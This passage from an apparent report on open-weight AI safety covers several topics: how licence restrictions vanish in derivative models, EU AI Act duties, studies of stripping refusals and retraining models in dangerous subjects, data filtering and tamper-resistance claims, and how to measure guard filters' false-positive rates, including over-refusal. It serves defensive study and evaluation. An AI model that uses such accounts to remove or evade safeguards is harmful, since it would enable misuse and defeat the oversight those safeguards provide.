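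Many other licence terms have little to do with safety. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) compares the commercial terms of NVIDIA, Meta and six other developers, including rules on redistribution and thresholds based on monthly users. Several of these companies released two models from the same family on the same day, one under a permissive licence and the other under a restrictive one, so an operator has to check the licence of the exact file it downloads. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises businesses to check again if they plan to fine-tune a model, redistribute the result or build a product on it, because each may bring extra obligations.

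### How use restrictions disappear from derivatives

Suppose a developer publishes a model under a licence that prohibits using it to make malware. Someone fine-tunes the model on medical texts and uploads the result. Another person compresses that version, and a third merges the compressed version with a different model. Each new model can do much of what the original could, but the restriction appears on its page only if the uploader includes it.

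Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and one derived from it. They then selected 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and traced their 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of derivation. They used an automatic classifier to identify licences with such restrictions. On 200 licences that a person and a language model also labelled, the classifier found 91% of the restrictive ones, and 96% of the licences it flagged were restrictive.

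The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would still show it after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The pattern was broadly similar for models descended from Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records which terms applied. They counted a model as undecidable if it or any of its ancestors had no recognisable licence information, or if it merged restricted and unrestricted models without enough evidence to resolve the conflict. Only 38% of models were decidable after one step. The share recovered somewhat over the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the point where it drops below 20% the "governance horizon".

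A decidable model may still be non-compliant. Xu and colleagues' decidable group includes models that declare a permissive licence even though an ancestor model's restrictions should still apply. An auditor can at least see that conflict and ask the uploader about it.

The same restrictions may still be legally binding when they are no longer visible. Xu and colleagues measured public evidence of the restrictions, not their legal force, in one snapshot of one platform. They studied limits on use, and clauses requiring a filter are much rarer. But a filter clause would be in the same licence text and could get lost in the same way, so an operator three steps downstream might break it without knowing it existed.

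Xu and colleagues simulated rules that Hugging Face could use to fill in missing licences automatically from a model's ancestors. Applying such a rule to fewer than half of the models with missing information left the horizon at seven steps. Many of these models have no ancestor with a clear licence to copy.

A rule that made every uploader declare a licence worked better. When it was applied to 75% of the models with missing information, it moved the horizon to 19.8 steps on average. But the simulation labelled a model as restricted if it had no ancestor to copy from, which would sometimes impose restrictions that nobody intended. Xu and colleagues also want licence information to travel with the weights, but acknowledge that methods for this are at an early stage.

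### What the EU asks of developers and modifiers

A government can fine or restrict a company that never agreed to a licence. The European Union's AI Act imposes mandatory duties on providers, roughly the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers comply. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

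According to that paper, the code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers cannot easily monitor open weights after release, the code encourages them to put safeguards in place beforehand, document the model clearly and warn downstream users about the risks. A developer could follow this advice without keeping a filter running on other people's servers, by training the model to refuse, publishing a guard model and explaining that the download does not include a running filter.

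The demands are heavier for models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. According to Tse and colleagues, a provider that releases such a model under an open licence must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. Incident reports are one way for regulators to learn of problems without access to private logs, but the provider must first learn of the incident.

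Documentation is easier for outsiders to inspect. Apertus's developers voluntarily publish Code of Practice documents but do not claim that these satisfy any legal obligation. That caution is sensible because a regulator may still find the documents inadequate.

A company that modifies an open model can become a provider too. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Putting a guard model in front of Inkling does not modify Inkling, so it would not make the homework company the provider of a new model under this test. Fine-tuning Inkling to sound friendlier to children probably wouldn't either.

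It is less clear whether removing a highly capable model's refusals counts as a significant change. The model may contain no new knowledge, but its systemic risk could rise considerably because anyone could now get it to answer harmful requests. If the change is significant, a company that removes the refusals and publishes the modified model would take on a provider's duties. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Even with a clear rule, a regulator would first have to identify whoever modified the model, and the only lead may be an anonymous account on a download platform.

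## Safeguards inside the weights and how well they last

A safeguard inside the weights comes with every copy of the model, including one on a fraudster's private machine, so it works without a regulator having to find anyone. But the fraudster can change the weights, so a developer also has to consider how much of the model's safety would remain after an attempt to remove it.

A safety claim about a model's weights can rest on any of three properties: the model refuses harmful requests, it lacks the knowledge to fulfil them, or it is not capable enough to be dangerous even after tampering. If someone asks for help producing a dangerous virus, a model trained to refuse may know a good deal about viruses but decline to help. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may try to help but get the details wrong. A less capable model may know the textbook facts but be unable to work out why an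 experiment failed.

All three models leave this person without useful help, but some of the obstacles are easier to overcome than others. If a model refuses, the person only has to get it to comply. If it lacks the necessary knowledge, the person has to find that knowledge elsewhere, such as in scientific papers. Low capability is usually the hardest to overcome, because the person would have to build a better model.

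### What a refusal score leaves out

A refusal score, such as Mistral's 96.6% for Large 4, describes only unmodified copies at best, because people can remove refusal training for a few hundred dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

Many open-weight models share this weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine forms of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had extra training meant to resist tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one form of tampering pushed the score above 0.74.

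Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they removed this limit, some models looked very harmful but may have been too damaged to give much practical help. A model can comply with harmful requests without giving useful answers, so developers need to test willingness and ability separately.

Operators can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, as Hossain and colleagues note. If the homework company fine-tunes its model to sound friendlier to children, it should run the refusal tests again, because the developer's score was for different weights. Every derivative on a download platform also has different weights from those the developer tested, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that no mechanism ensures that anyone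 evaluates derivatives before people use them.

### OpenAI's modified copies of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a modified copy could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

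They modified the model to remove its refusals, and the resulting copy refused almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general abilities. To make the model better at dangerous work, they also gave copies further training in biology or cybersecurity. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

OpenAI wanted to know whether any copy reached "High" capability, a threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the threshold, so a modified gpt-oss that was no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

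In biology, the modified gpt-oss and o3 performed similarly. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing on these tests.

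When a model refuses to answer a test, its score reveals little about its ability. One example is a biology test of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, but a tampered copy scored higher than the experts. That copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

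The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and in simulated computer networks all the models, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints. The released gpt-oss already did not refuse these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too early, all general weaknesses of AI agents.

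OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after this training. The conclusion is reasonable given the results, although OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. The company's failure to produce a more dangerous copy is more informative because it had more skill and money than most attackers would.

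Wallace and colleagues say they may still have underestimated the danger because their specialised training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain something by training the model on documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their comparison with other open-weight models, however, probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers can already obtain, because they did not give those models the same malicious training.

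Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

### The matching study of Inkling

In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab similarly trained variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. It reports that the variants gave no new uplift on these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber abilities. The company says none of them found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what open-weight models already allowed.

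The study, as the company describes it, was narrower than OpenAI's. The training aimed to make the variants comply, whereas OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at biology and hacking. The Inkling result is therefore a decent estimate of what someone could get by removing refusals, but weaker evidence of what a well-funded team could get by also training the model in a dangerous subject.

Thinking Machines Lab mainly asked whether releasing Inkling would add material risk beyond that of models people could already download, and concluded that this was unlikely. OpenAI asked a version of this question about gpt-oss, but also compared the model with a fixed threshold. A model that adds almost no risk beyond that of existing models can still be dangerous if those models are dangerous.

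A good argument for the relative standard is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding Inkling protects almost nobody and deprives everyone else of a useful model. But every developer can make this argument. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, none much better than the last, could gradually bring open-weight models to the High threshold. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk that each release adds.

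Thinking Machines Lab partly accepts this. It says it is important, but not sufficient, to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It says it also considered whether Inkling's image and audio abilities, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. The company expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

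### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that cannot rely on refusals might instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and were each trained on 550 billion tokens, but differed in whether the researchers had first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

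The filter began with a list of about 6,000 terms that are common in such documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, roughly nine in ten, stayed in the training data. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. A milder version did the same for the main phase of training, but for the final phase it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could readmit an ordinary biology text that mentioned pathogens. In the final phase, the strictest version removed 9.36% of the documents and the milder one removed 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

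O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about background knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained the models only far enough for the unfiltered ones to score about 50%. The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back into the filtered models, with up to 10,000 steps of further training (each a small update to the weights) on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was quite a demanding test of the filtering, because the text came from the same collection of papers as the test questions. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. In their comparison, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to produce nonsense when it starts to process a dangerous subject, failed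 after minor tampering.

In its post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, which led the research, calls the filtered models tamper-resistant rather than robust. Tamper-resistant here means that their scores stayed below the unfiltered model's after tampering. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes it will stop people who cannot get much data.

Filtering seems to have done little harm to the models' other abilities. The paper reports no observed loss of unrelated abilities, though EleutherAI's post says the strict filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The milder filter avoided this drop with little loss of protection. The models could still have lost some knowledge of ordinary biology that an average score doesn't show, because the filter also removed many harmless documents, as Casper and colleagues observe.

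The larger problem is that a model can use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. An operator could supply such information by connecting the model to a search engine. Circuit breaking helped against this, but people can remove it by tampering. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

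A search engine may not make up for all the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may apply to models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The abstracts in the experiment also contained exactly the information needed, and real search results often would not.

### Where data filtering works, and where it may not

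OpenAI had less success with filtering gpt-oss. It cut several biology-related datasets by about half, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but was trained without this cut. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut. Removing half of the material on a subject may leave enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. The models also differ greatly in size, so this is only a likely explanation. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

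According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data works best when a harmful ability depends on a whole field of science, and poorly for simple tendencies such as writing toxic text. Cybersecurity is difficult to filter because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Filtering would do almost nothing to prevent scam texts that impersonate a bank, because a model can write them if it can write ordinary polite messages, and nobody would want to remove those from the training data.

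*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering can prevent misuse more robustly than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after a model has learned it. Other researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. The update still describes technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall. Thinking Machines Lab sees early promise in filtering but warns that a capable model might work out by general reasoning what the filter removed.

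That warning is hard to assess from *Deep Ignorance* alone, because its models have less than 1% as many parameters as Inkling. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering. A developer of a very large model could cite *Deep Ignorance* as a reason to filter its training data, but would still have to test whether the model lacked the filtered knowledge.

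### How durability tests overstate resistance

A safeguard is durable if people cannot remove it by modifying the weights, or can do so only with much more difficulty. Several research groups have published encouraging results for training methods meant to make safeguards durable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two of these methods and found that small changes to the tests could make the safeguards fail.

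*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one of the methods and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its creators had considered. The method was meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from a finished model. The protected model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks. In the original tests, two had reportedly failed completely, and the third had raised the score to only about 45%.

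Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the scores varied widely because chance affects any training run, for instance through the order of the examples. The original results were within the range they found. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs raised the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. An attacker can repeat an attempt and keep the best copy, so a safeguard that usually works may still offer little protection.

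The wording around a question also affected scores. An earlier version of the protected model scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues used the standard test format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's chat format. The model still had knowledge that the standard test did not detect.

The later version did not have this problem, but it had become worse at ordinary tasks. It often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied with 32.2% of general harmful requests on one test, up from 22.2%. Some of the apparent loss of dangerous knowledge may therefore have been damage to the model as a whole, so a durability test should include harmless questions on the same subject.

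Both methods may still make some attacks harder, and Qi and colleagues credit their creators with stating which attacks they considered. But Casper and colleagues report the same pattern across research on defences, which often claims resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams test these defences, the best last only several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* used a different approach, but its figure of 10,000 steps also comes from the people who built the safeguard. EleutherAI has published the models and invited others to attack them.

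The number of fine-tuning steps is an awkward measure because, as Casper and colleagues note, even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be harder, but they say nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run their own copy can also manipulate prompts or internal states without changing the weights.

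Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for *Deep Ignorance* would be that after 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio when the prompt did not contain the answer.

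### What tests on modified copies cannot prove

Testing a modified copy of a model can show that the model is dangerous, but it cannot show that every possible modification is safe. A copy that reached High would have shown that OpenAI's model was dangerous, but the company's researchers did not produce one. Their study therefore shows only what one skilled team achieved with the data, tools and time it had. Someone who has downloaded the model may later do better with a training method that does not yet exist.

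The tests also measure harm indirectly, because researchers cannot ethically ask novices to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed. OpenAI mostly used harmless tasks that require similar skills. A score on these tasks, whether high or low, doesn't prove whether a novice could carry out an attack. Results in biology and hacking also can't be used to judge abilities the researchers did not test, such as writing messages for fraudsters.

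A claim that compares a model with others can become outdated even if the model never changes. This can happen soon, since Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones. In 2025, no version of gpt-oss could complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the fixes. The tasks are too different to show a rate of progress, but the gpt-oss result is not evidence that open-weight models in general are poor at hacking.

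These limits are a reason to test more thoroughly, but most developers have hardly begun. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, May 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the particular risks of open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" criteria, labeled PE1 to PE4, and check 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

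Casper co-authored that review as well as *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench*, so the three papers' agreement that developers should test tampered models is not independent. But others can easily check Casper and colleagues' finding that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contained no tampering tests. A company that reads such a report may learn how often the released model refuses, but not what the model could do once someone had removed the refusals.

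## False-positive rates and how to report them

Tampering tests measure what a model's weights can do. An operator that puts a filter in front of the model also needs to know how often the filter blocks harmless requests, which no test of the weights can measure.

A filter that checks a request can be right or wrong in two ways:

| | The filter blocks it | The filter allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), or miss |
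| Harmless request | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks:

FP / (FP + TN)

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter lets through:

FN / (FN + TP)

Some publications give the opposite figures. Recall is 1 minus the miss rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, or TP / (TP + FP). People easily confuse it with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that are blocked, because both involve wrongly blocked requests. F1 combines precision and recall in one score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

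F1 is convenient for ranking filters but hides which error they make. Suppose two filters face the same 100 harmful requests. One misses 18 of them and blocks nothing harmless. The other misses none but blocks 22 harmless requests. Both have an F1 of about 90%, although a hospital and a novelist would probably choose differently between them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by average F1 but also reports recall and specificity separately for this reason. (NVIDIA, which makes several of the models in the comparison, was a partner in the project.)

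### Moving the threshold

In this made-up test, an operator runs one filter on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 80 | 2% | 8% | 71% |

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones. A developer could advertise a false-positive rate of 0% by setting the threshold so high that the filter never blocks anything. The false-positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the miss rate at the same threshold.

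Refusal training involves a similar trade-off, though it has no threshold to adjust. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political manipulation. In one version, the average rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But that version also refused many more of the safe prompts in XSTest, a public test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words. It refused 185 of the 250 (74%), up from 5 (2%) before training. The drop in unsafe answers would make the training look extremely successful if it were reported alone.

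Where an operator has to choose, Artificial Analysis suggests favouring specificity (blocking fewer harmless requests) for consumer chat and creative tools, and recall (missing fewer harmful requests) for clinical tools and child safety.

### Why nearly every block can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and runs the filter above at a threshold of 0.5. The filter blocks 90 of the harmful requests (90%) and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones (1%). Only 90 of its 10,089 blocks are correct, so its precision is about 0.9%.

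The same filter had a precision of 90% in the operator's test. Its error rates have not changed, but one in 11 requests in the test was harmful, compared with only one in 10,000 in the traffic. F1 falls from 90% to under 2% for the same reason. The threshold with the highest F1 was 0.5 in the test but would be 0.8 in this traffic.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead even more. A filter that never blocked anything would be 99.99% accurate on this traffic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) used accuracy as the main measure of ten guard models, with false-positive and miss rates as secondary measures. By the paper's totals, 935 of its 1,445 prompts were harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless in practice but about 65% accurate on that test.

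The false-positive rate matters to people with harmless questions because it is their chance of being blocked, while precision matters to staff who review flagged requests. In the example, staff would read about 112 flagged requests for every harmful one they found. Precision matters even more if the service closes accounts automatically, since more than 99% of the blocks would count against innocent users.

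A filter with low precision can still be worth using. If each of the 90 harmful requests could have led to many deaths, blocking 9,999 harmless requests might be acceptable, especially if blocked users could simply reword their questions. But an operator that wanted half of its blocks to be correct, while still catching 90 harmful requests, could block only 90 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

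### Fifty calls in one task

A rate of 1% sounds tolerable for a single question. But an AI agent, such as a coding assistant that reads files and runs tests, may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. If a filter checks every call and each harmless call has a separate 1% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block in 50 calls is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If an operator checks both the request and the answer on every call of a harmless 50-call task, and each check independently has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one interruption is 63%. A filter that checks once per call needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to interrupt fewer than 5% of such tasks.

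These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent often sends the same file or conversation history with each call, so a phrase that triggers the filter once may trigger it every time. At one extreme, the filter blocks all 50 calls in 1% of tasks and none in the rest. At the other, it never blocks more than one call per task, and it interrupts 50% of tasks.

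Errors can also be concentrated among certain users. Suppose one task in ten involves chemistry, and the filter blocks 10% of calls in those tasks and none in any others. The average is still 1% per call. About 10% of all tasks are interrupted, compared with 39% when errors are spread evenly, but chemists are interrupted in more than 99% of their tasks. Operators with agent customers should therefore count interrupted tasks directly, since the same rate per call can produce very different numbers of them.

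### What zero blocks can prove

If a filter blocks none of 250 harmless prompts, its measured false-positive rate is 0%. The true rate could still be about 1.2%.

To see why, call the true rate p. The chance that the filter allows all 250 prompts is (1 − p)^250, assuming independent prompts. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be less than 5% likely, so the test rules out such rates at 95% confidence. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts. (This is a one-sided limit. The usual two-sided 95% interval would extend to about 1.5%.)

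At a true rate of 1.2%, the guardrail would wrongly block nearly 12,000 requests in the million-request example and, if errors were independent, interrupt about 45% of 50-call tasks. An operator needs about 3,000 harmless prompts without a block to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

The method for calculating the interval matters most when there are few blocks. Young used bootstrapping for accuracy, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, to see how much the score varies. If the original sample contains no blocks, every new sample also contains none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although Young describes the method as robust even for values near 0 or 1. An operator with few or no blocks should use an exact method, as in the calculation above, or the Wilson interval, a standard formula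 for proportions that gives sensible intervals near zero.

Near-duplicate prompts make any of these intervals too narrow. A set of 250 prompts made by rewording ten ideas 25 times each is closer to ten separate tests than to 250. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that estimate how difficult each test item is and where the variation in scores comes from. A small operator may not need such a model, but it should at least not count rewordings as independent evidence.

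### Ordinary traffic and benign look-alikes

A bigger sample does not help if it contains the wrong requests. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how often the filter will interrupt users. A set of benign look-alikes, such as the question about cleaning products, shows whether the filter can distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that resemble them. The false-positive rate is usually higher on the look-alikes, because testers choose them to be difficult.

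The public test sets that Artificial Analysis used include both real user prompts and hand-written ones. ToxicChat contains 5,083 usable prompts from people who tried a public chatbot demo, and roughly 7% of those prompts are toxic. XSTest's safe prompts were written by hand to include alarming words, so a filter that blocked 5% of them would not block 5% of a homework app's traffic unless such words were also common there.

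An operator who knows how common look-alikes are can combine the two rates. Suppose look-alikes make up one in 200 harmless requests, and the filter blocks 10% of them and 0.05% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is then about 0.1%, and about half of the wrong blocks fall on look-alikes. A toxicology student who often sends such requests would be blocked much more often than the overall rate suggests.

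Whether a request counts as harmless also depends on the policy. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share a model but need different limits on political topics. If an operator allowed persuasive campaign messages in only one of these products, blocking such a message would be a false positive there but correct in the other.

One study tested refusal training with 1,539 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt should be refused and the other answered. The prompts in each pair share a topic but differ in what the user wants. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut wrong refusals from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. An operator could also test a filter this way, with pairs written for its own policy.

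A mismatch between the policy and the labels can produce false positives that aren't the filter's mistakes. Artificial Analysis used the labels that came with its three test sets, while the guard models followed either their own policies or one that Artificial Analysis had written. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, for example, lists profanity and unauthorised advice among its unsafe categories. If it flags a harmless request that contains a swear word, it may be following its policy, but the flag counts as a false positive if the request is labelled "safe".

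### Why operators have to measure again

The developer of an open-weight guard model can test it on public sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and publish the results. But the developer cannot measure the false-positive rate on downstream traffic it never sees, and may not know which policy an operator has written. The homework company's users might ask about explosions in chemistry lessons every day, while the furniture shop's users almost never would. The same filter could easily have a much higher false-positive rate for the homework company than for the shop.

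An operator can estimate its own false-positive rate without labelling every request. It runs the filter on a random sample of traffic and records the verdicts, ideally before the filter starts blocking requests, because blocked users may reword their questions or leave. Reviewers then read the flagged requests and decide which were harmless. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example above, almost everything in the sample is harmless, so the number of wrong flags divided by the sample size is very close to the false-positive rate.

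This does not work for misses. In the million-request example, the filter allowed 10 harmful requests and 989,901 harmless ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the allowed requests would have about a 10% chance of finding even one miss. Operators therefore measure the miss rate on a separate set of known harmful prompts, which may not resemble what their real attackers send.

Labelling errors can considerably distort a low false-positive rate. Suppose 10,000 requests labelled harmless include 20 harmful ones. A filter with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% blocks about 10 of the harmless requests. If it also blocks 18 of the harmful ones, the measured rate is 0.28%, nearly three times the true rate. Reviewers should recheck each apparent false positive before counting it.

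Operators may soon have more help designing such tests. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes a NIST draft with a four-stage method for organisations to build AI evaluations around their own objectives.

### What to put on the record

Suppose Northgate Hosting, the invented company from earlier, has replaced its guard model with a classifier that scores each request. The table lists what Northgate should publish about the new filter, why a customer would need each item, and what the company might write.

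| Field | Reason to include it | Northgate's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Filter version | An update can change every rate | Northgate Input Filter 2.1, with no other filter active |
| Policy | It determines which requests count as harmless | Usage policy of 1 September 2026, published in full |
| Threshold | Moving it changes both error rates | Blocks scores of 0.50 or higher |
| Sample source and size | Traffic and look-alikes answer different questions, and small samples leave wide intervals | 20,000 requests drawn at random from customer traffic, 1–14 September; 500 look-alikes written by staff and never used for training |
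| Languages | A filter may work well in one and badly in another | Traffic: 82% English, 11% Spanish, 7% other. Look-alikes: half English, half Spanish |
| Labelling | Wrong labels create or hide errors | Two reviewers read every blocked request and 1,000 allowed ones without seeing the verdicts; a third settled disagreements |
| Unit counted | A rate per request differs from a rate per conversation or task | One user request, with the conversation before it |
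| False-positive rate and 95% interval | The interval shows how far chance could have moved the result | Traffic: 40 of 19,996, or 0.20% (0.15–0.27%). Look-alikes: 30 of 500, or 6.0% (4.2–8.4%). Wilson intervals |
| Miss rate at the same threshold | Any filter can avoid false positives by blocking less | 48 of 400 harmful test prompts, or 12% (9.2–15.6%) |
| Subgroup results | An average can hide a group that the filter blocks often | Look-alikes: English 8 of 250 (3.2%), Spanish 22 of 250 (8.8%) |
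| What a block does | A request to reword costs a user less than a closed account | The user sees a notice and can try again; a third block in one day sends the account to staff |
| Date | Traffic, attacks and filters change | Tested 15–18 September 2026 |

The filter blocked 44 of the 20,000 traffic requests, and reviewers judged four of these harmful. The false-positive rate is therefore 40 out of the 19,996 requests recorded as harmless, or about 0.2%. Reviewers read 1,000 of the allowed requests and found none harmful, and a few harmful requests among the unread ones would hardly change the rate.

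A company that runs an English-language help desk could reasonably expect a false-positive rate near 0.20%. The 8.8% rate is more relevant to a Spanish chemistry tutor. A company that builds agents might estimate that the filter would interrupt nearly 10% of its 50-call tasks, assuming errors are independent. Because Northgate measured single requests, the company would then have to count real interruptions to check the estimate.

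Counts are as important as percentages. Young's list of sources adds up to 610 harmless prompts, but the printed total is 510. If a filter had blocked ten of them, its false-positive rate would be 1.6% using the first total and 2.0% using the second. Northgate avoids this problem by publishing the numerator and denominator of each rate.

The filter version should include anything else that could change a verdict. For a guard model that is given a written policy, this means the exact prompt and the text-generation settings. Young ran guard models with some randomness in their output, whereas Artificial Analysis set randomness to the minimum and published its prompts. The operator should also say what happens when the guard model returns no usable verdict, because Young found that two guard models sometimes produced harmful content instead of classifying the request.

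If several filters run together, the record should cover the combination as well as each filter. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless requests could together block from 1% to 2%, depending on how often they block the same ones. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives similar advice about safeguards in general. Testing safeguards separately helps to locate a weakness, while testing them together shows more clearly how the system will behave in use.

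Because the exact threshold and policy could also help attackers, Northgate could share them with customers under a confidentiality agreement and publish everything else. The rates would still be informative if Northgate confirmed that they all came from the same threshold and policy.

### What official guidance covers

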